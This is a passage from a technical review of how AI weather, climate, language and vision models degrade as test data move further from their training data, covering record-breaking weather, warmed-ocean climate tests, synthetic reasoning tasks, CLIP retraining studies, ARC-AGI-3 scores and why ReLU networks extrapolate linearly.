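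But StormGen's instructions specified an extreme storm, as defined from the training data, though not the withheld storm's duration or intensity. FourCastNet had to use the state of the atmosphere to predict whether a storm would become extreme. Given the first hours of an ordinary shower and the same instructions, StormGen should again produce an extreme storm, which is appropriate for a generator but would be a false alarm in a forecast.

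The 34.4% is therefore not a hit rate, and it can't be used to infer how likely an extreme storm was. Using it as a point on a degradation curve would also require the corresponding share for ordinary storms.

A further problem in the Harvey test was that StormGen's storms were typically too wet. From a single hour of rain, it generated 64 continuations lasting 32 to 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record. Over two watersheds north of Houston, their median rainfall in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, 60% above the reference of 168 mm, although the reference lay within their range. Tsao and colleagues report that StormGen generally tends to generate long, wet storms, and say that its scenarios need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such storms occur.

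In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) work backwards from a chosen outcome. They make small changes to the starting conditions of a real storm, Hurricane Fiona of 2022, until a weather model turns it west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The resulting storm has a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The method could supply many new test cases, but the reference answers would have to come from a different model, because a model tested on storms it computed itself would score perfectly whether or not they were realistic.

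### Sorting events by how far they broke the record

A degradation curve can be measured without retraining a model. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took existing forecasts and sorted real events by how far they went beyond the training data. For each land location and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. An event in the test year counted as a record if it passed the relevant value, and the margin by which it did so was the size of the shift. For example, a July temperature of 41 °C where the old record was 38 °C has a margin of 3 °C.

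The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

Across all weather conditions, the AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES. On record-breaking weather, HRES was better than every AI model at almost all lead times, and the gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

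For forecasts two days ahead, the AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. The models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and this bias also grew with the margin. HRES's error was nearly constant on cold records, and it had only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

Zhang and colleagues compare the pattern to a soft cap on the predictions near the most extreme value in the training data. A hard cap at the old record would give a bias of −3 °C for an event 3 °C above the record. The bias also explains the straight line. The squared total error is the squared bias plus the variance of the remaining error, so when the bias is large, the total error is close to the size of the bias. For example, if the remaining error has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, biases of 1, 3 and 6 °C give total errors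 of 1.8, 3.4 and 6.2 °C.

Each point on these curves covers all events that beat the record by *at least* a given margin. The point for 1 °C therefore includes events that beat the record by 5 °C, which smooths the curve and could hide a bend.

A temperature 3 °C above the record is far more unusual in the tropics than in Siberia, because tropical temperatures vary much less from day to day. Dividing the margin above the record by the local spread of temperatures would make locations more comparable, much like measuring shift in widths of the training range.

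Weather that breaks a local record may be ordinary elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this case. The successful forecast is consistent with the transfer of skill between ocean basins, and it suggests that how far an event exceeds the local record can overstate how unfamiliar it is to a model trained on the whole globe.

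The published confidence bands are probably too narrow because they treat the records as independent. A heatwave that covers a thousand grid cells counts as a thousand records each time it is measured, although it is one event. Keeping only the largest exceedance per month at each location didn't change the ranking, but the same heatwave is still counted at neighbouring locations.

### The forecaster's dilemma

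Zhang and colleagues chose their test cases by the observed weather, which nobody knew when the forecasts began. This can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose the record is 34 °C and, given today's information, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with mean 30 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 30 °C. The table compares this forecast with an exaggerated one of 34.75 °C over many such days.

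| Days included | Average outcome | Bias of 30 °C forecast | Bias of 34.75 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 30.0 °C | 0 | +4.75 |
| Days above 34 °C | 34.75 °C | −4.75 | 0 |
| Days above 36 °C | 36.6 °C | −6.6 | −1.8 |

On the record days, the exaggerated forecast looks perfect and the best forecast looks almost 5 °C too low. A score computed only on extreme outcomes favors forecasters who always predict extremes, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

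The last row is especially relevant to the record curves. Even the best possible forecast has a bias that grows with the margin, so a growing bias is not enough to show that a model cannot extrapolate. The effect is smaller when forecasts are more certain, as they usually are two days ahead, but it doesn't disappear.

To avoid rewarding models that exaggerate, Zhang and colleagues report errors over all weather, where such models would do badly. They also measure recall, the share of actual records that a model predicted, and precision, the share of predicted records that happened. Raising every forecast would improve recall but lower precision. HRES had a better combination of recall and precision than the AI models for heat, cold and wind. The AI models predicted too few records.

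Finally, they used only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had the lower error. Selecting cases this way avoids rewarding exaggerated forecasts, but it also excludes every record that GraphCast failed to predict, and those misses matter most for warnings.

The best evidence against a pure selection effect is that HRES was tested on the same selected events and showed much less bias. The main comparison isn't quite even, because the records are defined using ERA5, while HRES is scored against its own analysis of the weather, which was slightly less extreme for those events. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with records taken from that analysis, using the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. HRES again performed better, even though this version of GraphCast had been trained on data that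 included the test year.

It is less certain that the AI models' remaining shortfall comes from extrapolation. Models trained to minimise squared error predict an average of the possible outcomes, which flattens peaks whether or not they are records. Extending the curves to events just short of the record would help to separate this flattening from a failure to extrapolate. The bias should change steadily through the record if flattening is the cause, but the curve should bend there if the models cannot predict values beyond it.

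### Newer models on 178 cyclones

All three of these AI models make a single forecast. Many newer models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes, so they should flatten peaks less. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these ensemble models with IFS-ENS, the European centre's physics-based ensemble, on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025.

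Storm paths were scored by turning the predicted positions into a probability map and measuring the probability density at the true position. In 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN did better than IFS-ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms that had enough data to score, and an operational version of GenCast did better on 78%. FGN's average advantage in the logarithm of the density was 0.93, so it typically gave the true position about 2.5 times the density that IFS-ENS did. The results were closer for 2021 to 2023, when GenCast did better than IFS-ENS on 68% of 106 storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

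In 2025, the AI models FGN and GenCast improved on IFS-ENS by a larger percentage around cyclones than over the whole globe, on a score that combined wind, pressure and other variables. They also placed the strongest winds more accurately. If the models were good only at ordinary weather, their advantage should have been smaller near cyclones.

FGN and GenCast still produced storms with peak winds that were too weak, but the storms had a realistic structure. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the reference value of −0.88.

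These results weaken the general claim that AI models fail on extremes, but they don't contradict the withheld-cyclone test. Chalumeau and colleagues tested models on new storms, but the training data still contained other strong cyclones. A cyclone's path also depends mainly on large-scale winds that aren't rare, and the restricted FourCastNet networks predicted paths well too.

Selecting storms raises the same problem as selecting records. Every storm in the test reached hurricane strength at some point, so the test would not penalize a model that predicted cyclones too often. The path score also ignored ensemble members in which the tracking software didn't find the storm. The software found a matching storm in an average of 79% of FGN's members and 66% of IFS-ENS's, so leaving those members out probably did not create FGN's advantage.

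Weak winds may come partly from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. Its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, was trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as forecasts from leading operational models with lead times at least a day shorter.

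### Warming the oceans

Climate models need to work further outside the historical record than weather models, because people use them to study a climate that doesn't exist yet. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, argue that a model cannot learn from observations alone how the climate responds to conditions nobody has observed. They want stress tests outside the training distribution to be a minimum requirement for AI climate models.

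*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. Six groups submitted eight AI models of the atmosphere, nearly all trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The models take sea surface temperature and sea ice extent as inputs and simulate the atmosphere. The groups ran them with historical sea surface temperatures, then repeated the run twice, once with those temperatures 2 K (2 °C) higher everywhere and once with them 4 K higher. The test measures how the simulated average climate changes between the runs.

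According to physics-based models and theory, air over the oceans should warm by about as much as the water, and air over land should warm more. The AI models produced very different results. The table also shows the "sea temperature" each model was given over land, where many networks still require a value.

| Model | Response over land | Sea temperature over land |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | warms more than the ocean | none needed |
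| DLESyM | warms more than the ocean | interpolated, then raised |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | warms, but no more than the ocean | constant, not raised |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | cools | none needed |
| cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | cools | constant, not raised |

Three models thus predicted that warmer oceans would cool the land, which is implausible. They also underestimated the warming over the oceans.

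The last column shows that the models did not all receive the same shift. For those with a constant value over land, warming the oceans also created an artificial jump in temperature at every coast. This jump doesn't explain the pattern, because the ArchesWeather models had it and didn't cool, while ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled even though it had no constant land value. Built-in physics isn't the whole explanation either, because DLESyM has no physical equations but responded similarly to NeuralGCM-HRD, which combines them with a network.

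The three models that cooled over land, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, also captured the observed warming less well than the others in the held-out decade from 2015 to 2024, when the shift was much smaller. With so few models, this overlap could be partly chance, but it suggests that errors on the recent trend can help predict errors in a warmer climate.

Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, measured how much five of the models disagreed about temperatures over land. The variance between them rose from 0.73 K² in the historical run to 1.42 K² with oceans 2 K warmer, though the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The calculation leaves out cBottle and MD-1.5, two of the three models that cooled over land, so it probably understates the divergence. The cooling is more serious evidence of failure than the disagreement,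 which doesn't prove failure on its own, since five physics-based models had a variance of 2.18 K² even under historical conditions.

This test warms the oceans by the same amount everywhere, but real warming is uneven, and Landsberg and colleagues themselves call the scenario "idealized". A model's result on the test may therefore not predict how well it would do with a realistic pattern of warming. The test's advantages are that the shift has a known size, leaves the pattern of sea temperatures unchanged, and follows an experiment that climate scientists already run on physics-based models.

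Warming every sea by 4 K moves some further from the training data than others. A sea at 15 °C warms to 19 °C, which is common elsewhere in the data, but the warmest tropical waters go from around 30 °C to 34 °C, which hardly any sea in the record reaches.

A more basic problem is that the AI models don't receive the carbon dioxide concentration, because it rose so steadily that a network could use it to infer the date and memorise when particular events happened. But in the training data, warm oceans coincided with high carbon dioxide, so a model may have learned their joint effect and attributed all of it to the oceans. The test, however, warms the oceans without adding carbon dioxide. Beucler and colleagues address this with their other minimum requirement, that each influence on the climate should enter the model in a form that lets it vary independently.

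### When a physics-based model supplies the answer

Henn and colleagues say there is "no definitive ground truth" for the warmer oceans. As a reference they used GFDL-CM4, a physics-based climate model from a US government laboratory, which had a run available for 4 K but not for 2 K. (Using seasons as a stand-in for climate change would keep real observations as the reference, but only for conditions that already occur.)

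In the historical climate, most of the AI models were closer to ERA5 than GFDL-CM4 was. The argument for using GFDL-CM4 as the reference is that its main equations, such as those for the motion of air, still hold when the oceans are warmer, while a relation learned from past data may not. Other parts of GFDL-CM4, including its treatment of clouds, rely on approximations that may be less reliable in a new climate, so a difference of a few tenths of a degree from it is weak evidence that an AI model is wrong. Cooling over land is stronger evidence because it also contradicts well-understood physics. Comparing the AI models with several physics-based models would show which differences are larger than those among the physics-based models themselves.

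The record and cyclone tests compare forecasts with observations or analyses. HRES and IFS-ENS, the physics-based models, instead help control for how difficult each event was to forecast.

Testers can also use a physics-based model to generate both the training data and the test data, which gives them exact answers for conditions far outside the historical record. Sun and colleagues suggest a version of this for rare events, because a climate model can simulate hundreds of years of weather, which ERA5 lacks. Testers could train an AI model on a few decades of the simulation, then test it on storms from later centuries or on a run with warmer oceans. They could measure its errors exactly against the simulation, but those errors would not reflect the differences between the simulation and the real world.

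## How can extrapolation be tested when the training data are vast or undisclosed?

Testers of weather models usually know which years of data the models learned from. Large language models learn from much of the public web, and many image models learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures. Developers often don't disclose the data, and even a public dataset is too big for anyone to read through. A tester can write a new puzzle and score a model on it, but can't tell how far the puzzle is from the training data, so the score can't be used to plot how performance changes with that distance.

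Researchers work around vast or undisclosed training data by training small models on data they made themselves, by generating problems of increasing complexity, by removing the most familiar examples from a public training set and retraining, or by distorting images in ways unlikely to be found on the web.

### Closed worlds with known distances

*Beyond the Training Distribution* uses short arithmetic programs. Each takes a number x and applies up to six operations, such as addition, division, sine or square root. The researchers listed about 7 million of these programs and trained small transformers (the design behind language models) to write a program that matches 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs.

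They measured the distance between programs in two ways, by structure and by behaviour. The program x + x − x behaves the same as x but has a different structure. For each measure, they found the centre of the collection, drew a sphere around it that contained 80% of the programs, and trained models only on the programs inside. The table gives the share of unseen programs that the models got right on the first attempt.

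| Distance used to draw the sphere | Tested inside | Tested outside |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |

The models succeeded about 30% less often when the structure was unfamiliar, but unfamiliar behaviour did not lower their scores. With ten attempts per problem, scores rose to 41.6% inside the structural sphere and 30.5% outside it, so the gap remained. It was wider for larger models. The models were given the behaviour and had to produce the structure, so the shift that lowered performance was in their output.

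No matched model was trained on the programs outside the sphere, so those programs might simply be harder. Another result suggests that they aren't much harder. Models trained on programs spread evenly over the space of structures solved 18.4% of a test set spread the same way, though that test set also included ordinary programs.

The spread of the training data also affected how well models generalised. Models trained on programs spread evenly over behaviours solved 30.5% of tests of the same kind but only about 10% of the other two kinds. Models trained on a sample that varied both structure and behaviour solved about 19% of all three kinds. Choosing a model by its in-distribution score would therefore have selected the one that degraded most.

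In a supplementary experiment, the researchers kept only the shortest training program for each behaviour, and the best score fell from about 30% to about 2%. Training on several programs for the same function had probably helped a great deal. But the training set also shrank from a million programs to 100,000, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler world to study chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. This world has two basic operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The model has to apply two operations in a row and write out the steps. The scores in the table are for the whole response, including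 the steps. The last column shows how much editing the response needs, with 0 for none.

| Test | Exactly right | Editing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 0 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0.17 |
| Only unfamiliar operations | 0% | 0.30 |

The exact score drops to almost nothing at the first shift, so it can't distinguish the three shifted tests, while the editing score rises steadily. Zhao and colleagues formally define shift size as total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of examples. This distance reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the training and test examples don't overlap. That is true of all three tests, so the study needs a separate measure to rank them.

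They also changed the length and format of the questions. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make the length four. Inserting a stray symbol into the question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing an existing symbol. Some of the loss from format changes is probably unavoidable, since deleting a letter from the string removes information the answer depends on.

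The models failed on new combinations but learned them quickly when these made up about 15 of every 100,000 fine-tuning examples. A few examples were also enough in the materials tests. A tester would have little chance of ruling out so small a share in a web-sized training set.

The word "mirage" is too strong for this evidence. Training on two operations in at most three combinations does little to teach a model that operations combine freely, while a large language model's training data contain an enormous variety of combinations. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but on the same narrow letter puzzles. The experiment therefore provides clear evidence about the effects of narrow training, but much less about models trained broadly.

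### Longer problems are also harder

Researchers can study existing models more directly by giving them generated problems of increasing complexity. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) uses 40 templates for mathematics problems, each with its own measure of complexity, such as the size of a matrix or the number of sides of a polygon. It tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on the simplest problems and fell towards zero as complexity rose. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the levels at which these four failed are out of date, but such curves remain just as hard to interpret.

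Complex problems, however, usually take more steps, which gives a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose one model gets each step right with probability 0.98, regardless of the problem's length. A second model does equally well for the first 20 steps, the length of the longest solution in its training data, and then drops to 0.95 per step. If one wrong step makes the final answer wrong, their scores are as follows:

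| Steps | Steady model | Model that weakens after step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 20 | 67% | 67% |
| 50 | 36% | 14% |
| 100 | 13% | 1% |

Both curves fall towards zero, but only the second model fails to extrapolate. One way to tell the models apart is to take the nth root of the score on problems with n steps, which gives the average accuracy per step. This average is 0.98 at every length for the steady model but falls to about 0.96 at 100 steps for the other.

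Real models don't fit this calculation exactly, because they check their work and revise their answers. In OMEGA, about 38% of wrong responses at the lowest complexity had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Sun and colleagues therefore examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix-rank problems, which have a mostly fixed method of solution. As the matrices grew, explicit calculation fell from about 65% of the text to below 40%, and guesses about the final answer took its place. The calculations that remained became more accurate. Accumulated slips therefore don't fully explain the wrong answers, since the model also changed how it worked. But it may have calculated less because the work was long, whether or not the problems were unfamiliar.

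Repeated attempts can also help show whether a model's failures are random slips. If slips hold a model to a 2% success rate on each problem, it should solve nearly half of the problems at least once in 32 independent tries. On puzzles about distributing letters among containers, extra attempts brought accuracy close to 100% at low complexity. At level 6, a program needed to track only 36 distinct states to solve one example, yet accuracy stayed at zero even with extra attempts, which rare slips alone would not explain.

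The cleanest check is testing problems shorter than those in training. Zhao and colleagues' models, trained on four-letter strings, failed on three-letter ones, and extra steps can't explain that failure. In the arithmetic-program study, training covered every length up to six operations, and the models solved roughly the same share of problems at each length. That makes sense if the models had more trouble with unfamiliar structure than with length itself, although six operations is a short range.

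Sun and colleagues also controlled part of the training. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 problems from the two lowest difficulty levels. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The training range is known only for this extra training, since the model's earlier training may have included harder versions of the same problems.

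OMEGA also tests two kinds of novelty other than complexity. One set of problems combines skills that the model was trained on separately. For example, a model trained to find common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training improved the separate skills much more reliably than their combination. In the other set, the method used in training becomes unworkable and the problem needs a different idea. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases, and training made it worse on the matrix problems. These tests rely less on length, but problems that need a new idea are also harder for people, so the tests don't isolate unfamiliarity either.

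### Taking the familiar images out

If the training data are public, researchers can change them and retrain the model. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, classifies a picture by choosing the best-fitting caption. It recognises the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test far better than models trained on ImageNet photographs do. Those drawings are unfamiliar to a model that has seen little except photographs, but the web, where CLIP's training data came from, contains many sketches.

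Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared the test drawings with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% for drawings with no close counterpart to as much as 69% for those with a duplicate. This correlation doesn't show that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, because common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often drawn.

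To find out, they measured each test drawing's similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the drawing than that ImageNet picture. This is stricter than deleting duplicates, because it leaves a training set no closer to any test drawing than ImageNet is. They started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images, added ImageNet, and deleted 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the total.

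When retrained from scratch without the pictures most similar to the drawings, CLIP scored 44.8% on the drawings, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14%, so CLIP lost only about 5 points of its 36-point advantage. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain even that loss, since removing redundant images to shrink LAION from 400 million to 200 million had lowered accuracy by less than a point.

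This is strong evidence against the idea that CLIP did well mainly because it had seen near-copies of the test images, but weaker evidence that it can extrapolate to drawings, because many drawings remained in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the sketches of dogs closest to a test sketch leaves sketches of cats, from which the model can still learn what sketches look like. A stricter experiment would remove every drawing, but it is hard to say whether a tattoo, or a small sketch on an object in a photograph, should count as one. The follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), trains classifiers on 13,000 hand-labelled images to sort LAION into natural images, renditions such as drawings, and ambiguous cases. Researchers can then train on only the natural images, plus any others that the classifiers mislabel as natural.

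The method requires a lot of computation, since each retraining took several days on eight graphics processors. It also requires access to the training data, so outsiders can't apply it to most leading language models.

### Distortions unlikely to be on the web

Another option is to make test images so strange that the training data probably contain nothing like them. The usual test, ImageNet-C, adds corruptions such as blur, noise and compression artefacts to ImageNet photographs. These were unfamiliar to models trained on clean photographs, but in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similar corruptions among LAION's web images. A model trained on web images may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen blurred photographs.

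Their replacement applies six artificial distortions to photographs. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures with matching colours, one covers it with stickers, and one breaks it into bent vertical lines. The others add geometric shapes, digital glitches, or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. With five intensities of each, the test has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair.

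The best evidence that LAION-C images are farther from web data than ImageNet-C images is the Fréchet distance between network features, which was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The study also argues that LAION-C must be farther because models do worse on it. Using that argument to draw a degradation curve would be circular, because the curve needs a distance measured independently of the error.

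Li and colleagues also used difficulty to set the intensity scale, choosing levels so that accuracy would decline gradually until either people or a particular vision model could only guess at the highest level. The smooth decline therefore partly reflects how the levels were chosen, and level 4 isn't twice as far from the training data as level 2.

The distortions left enough information to recognise the objects, since fine-tuning a large model on distorted training images raised its accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. Nineteen people also took the test, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, although some models may have done so by using clues in the background. If models also do this well on unfamiliar corruptions, familiarity can't fully explain ten years of progress on corrupted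 photographs.

LAION-C will become a weaker test of extrapolation if developers train on it. Li and colleagues ask them not to, except for analysis, but nobody can enforce this when the training data are secret.

### How quickly a test of novelty ages

ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast scores on such a test can change. It consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of them, while the best leading model in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

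Part of the steepness comes from the scoring. The score for each completed level is the human number of actions divided by the model's number, squared, with a cap for unusually efficient play. A model that finished every level in twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%. Later levels count for more, and the official test stops a model after five times the human number of actions. In a game with five levels, the first level carries 1/15 of the weight, so a model that finished only that level, right at the limit, would earn 1/15 × (1/5)², or 0.27%. The March models were therefore doing very badly, but a jump from 0.5% to 70% doesn't mean a model became 140 times better at learning games.

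The test setup also makes a large difference to scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 98.6% with a setup of this kind. The model and the games were the same, so the 36-point gap can't reflect a difference in distance from the training data.

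The rise on the standard setup is harder to interpret, because new models have new training data. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that the two earlier ARC tests, which used grids of coloured squares, lost their novelty because models were trained on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent such puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. As evidence of such training, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which correctly named the colours that ARC puzzles assign to the numbers 3 and 6, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much the familiarity helped. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on the second test also rose, from 24% to 91% in a year.

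The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and kept 110 private. It designed the private games to be harder than the public ones and different from them. This makes training on the public games less useful, but the foundation can't control how closely the private games resemble a developer's other training data. The foundation also found that support programs hand-built around known games transfer poorly. With one such program, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

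Some of the improvement probably comes from better handling of new games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. They learned each game by testing hypotheses and saving confirmed rules in files. But Frieder designed the system for this competition, and one of the submissions used weights that had undergone reinforcement learning, so its score doesn't measure how a general-purpose model handles an unfamiliar task.

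We can't tell from a test score alone whether a model extrapolates better than its predecessor or was trained on data closer to the test. Suppose a model's accuracy starts at 100% and falls by 10 points for each unit of distance from its training data. On a test 6 units away, it scores 40%. If its successor scores 80% on the same test, the successor's accuracy may fall by only about 3.3 points per unit over the same 6 units, or it may still fall by 10 points per unit, with new training data that lie only 2 units from the test.

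Testers could learn more by giving both models new games that were designed after both had finished training and are as hard for people as the old ones. If the successor's lead were much smaller on the new games, its larger lead on the old ones would probably have come from training data closer to those games. If the lead were the same, better extrapolation would be more plausible, though the successor might still have trained on more games of that general kind.

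## Why does error grow with distance, and can the growth be predicted?

Training checks a model's predictions only on the training data, so models that fit that data equally well can differ everywhere else, as with the straight line fitted to the parabola. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states the general result that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree on the window to any chosen precision and disagree arbitrarily outside it.

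The study compares the sine wave with the polynomial that approximates it, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880. Between −π and π, the two never differ by more than 0.007, so a network with an error of 1% on that range could have learned either. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, while the polynomial is 11.9 at 2π and 796 at 3π.

Predicting how fast error grows therefore requires an assumption about the true rule and some knowledge of the model, in addition to the training data and the distance from them. In the same study, a network trained on x alone had a high error outside the window, while the same design had an error below 1% when its inputs were sin x and cos x. Those inputs build in the assumption that the rule repeats. If the data had come from the polynomial, the same inputs would have made the network's predictions repeat, and they would have been wrong.

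### What a network does where it has no data

The shape of a network's predictions outside its training data depends largely on its activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. The most common one, ReLU, returns 0 for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The output of a ReLU network therefore consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last kink. The S-shaped tanh and sigmoid functions level off instead.

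Any ReLU network's predictions eventually become linear as inputs move away from the origin in a fixed direction. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens close to the training data. It proved that for very wide two-layer networks, the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, and the difference between them shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In experiments with networks of many depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

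The degradation curve can be roughly predicted near the training data. If a ReLU network has the correct value and slope at the edge of the data, its error a small distance d beyond that edge is about half the true rule's second derivative times d². For y = x², the error is exactly d².

*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares activation functions in networks that predict how far soil sinks under a load, which it does more and more slowly. The ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks all fitted the first two years to within 2 to 3 mm, and all failed on the years up to the tenth. The ReLU network's predictions grew in a straight line, while the other two networks' predictions levelled off. The table shows idealised versions of both behaviours for the parabola and for a made-up soil that settles by 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) mm after t years.

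| True rule | Training data end at | Test at | True value | Continues straight | Levels off at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | x = 1 | x = 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Soil settlement | 2 years | 10 years | 99 mm | 210 mm | 63 mm |

The straight continuation fits the parabola better and the soil much worse. *Exactness at Inference* points out that when the true rule levels off, a network that also levels off can keep a small error without learning anything about the region. A flat degradation curve may therefore result from a lucky match between the activation function and the test.

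A network can extrapolate exactly if its design can express the true rule and the training data cover enough of it. For networks that compute functions made of straight pieces, *Exactness at Inference* requires every kink in the true rule to lie inside the training region. If a network is trained on y = |x| only between 1 and 2, its data cover just one straight piece, and it would probably predict −1 at x = −1, where the answer is 1. Xu and colleagues proved that wide two-layer ReLU networks learn a linear rule everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input never varied in training or some inputs were always positive.

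A network that can express the rule may still extrapolate it poorly. Two-layer networks with x² as their activation function extrapolated a quadratic rule well, but four-layer ones didn't. The deeper networks can also produce higher powers of x, and small amounts of those powers add little error inside the training range but a lot outside it.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that in networks that take images or text, the outputs instead moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best answer the network could give without seeing its input. For a classifier, that answer is how often each class occurs in the training data. The trend appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions.

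Kang and colleagues propose that each layer of a trained network responds strongly to only a few patterns, those common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants stored in the layers make up most of the output. They measured this shrinkage directly in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also found exceptions to the trend, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

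The two studies reached different but compatible results because they looked at different shifts. Xu and colleagues, who found that predictions follow a straight line for ever, moved inputs outwards to larger values. A ReLU network without stored constants doubles its output when all its inputs double, so its output can't settle to a constant under that shift. Kang and colleagues, who found that predictions do settle to a constant, mostly changed what the inputs looked like, for example by rotating digits. For the heated rod, much higher temperatures would be the first kind of shift, and a new shape of temperature profile with the same peak would be closer to the second. Error can grow without limit under the first kind, but it may flatten near the error of a constant guess under the second.

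### Fourier neural operators and unseen frequencies

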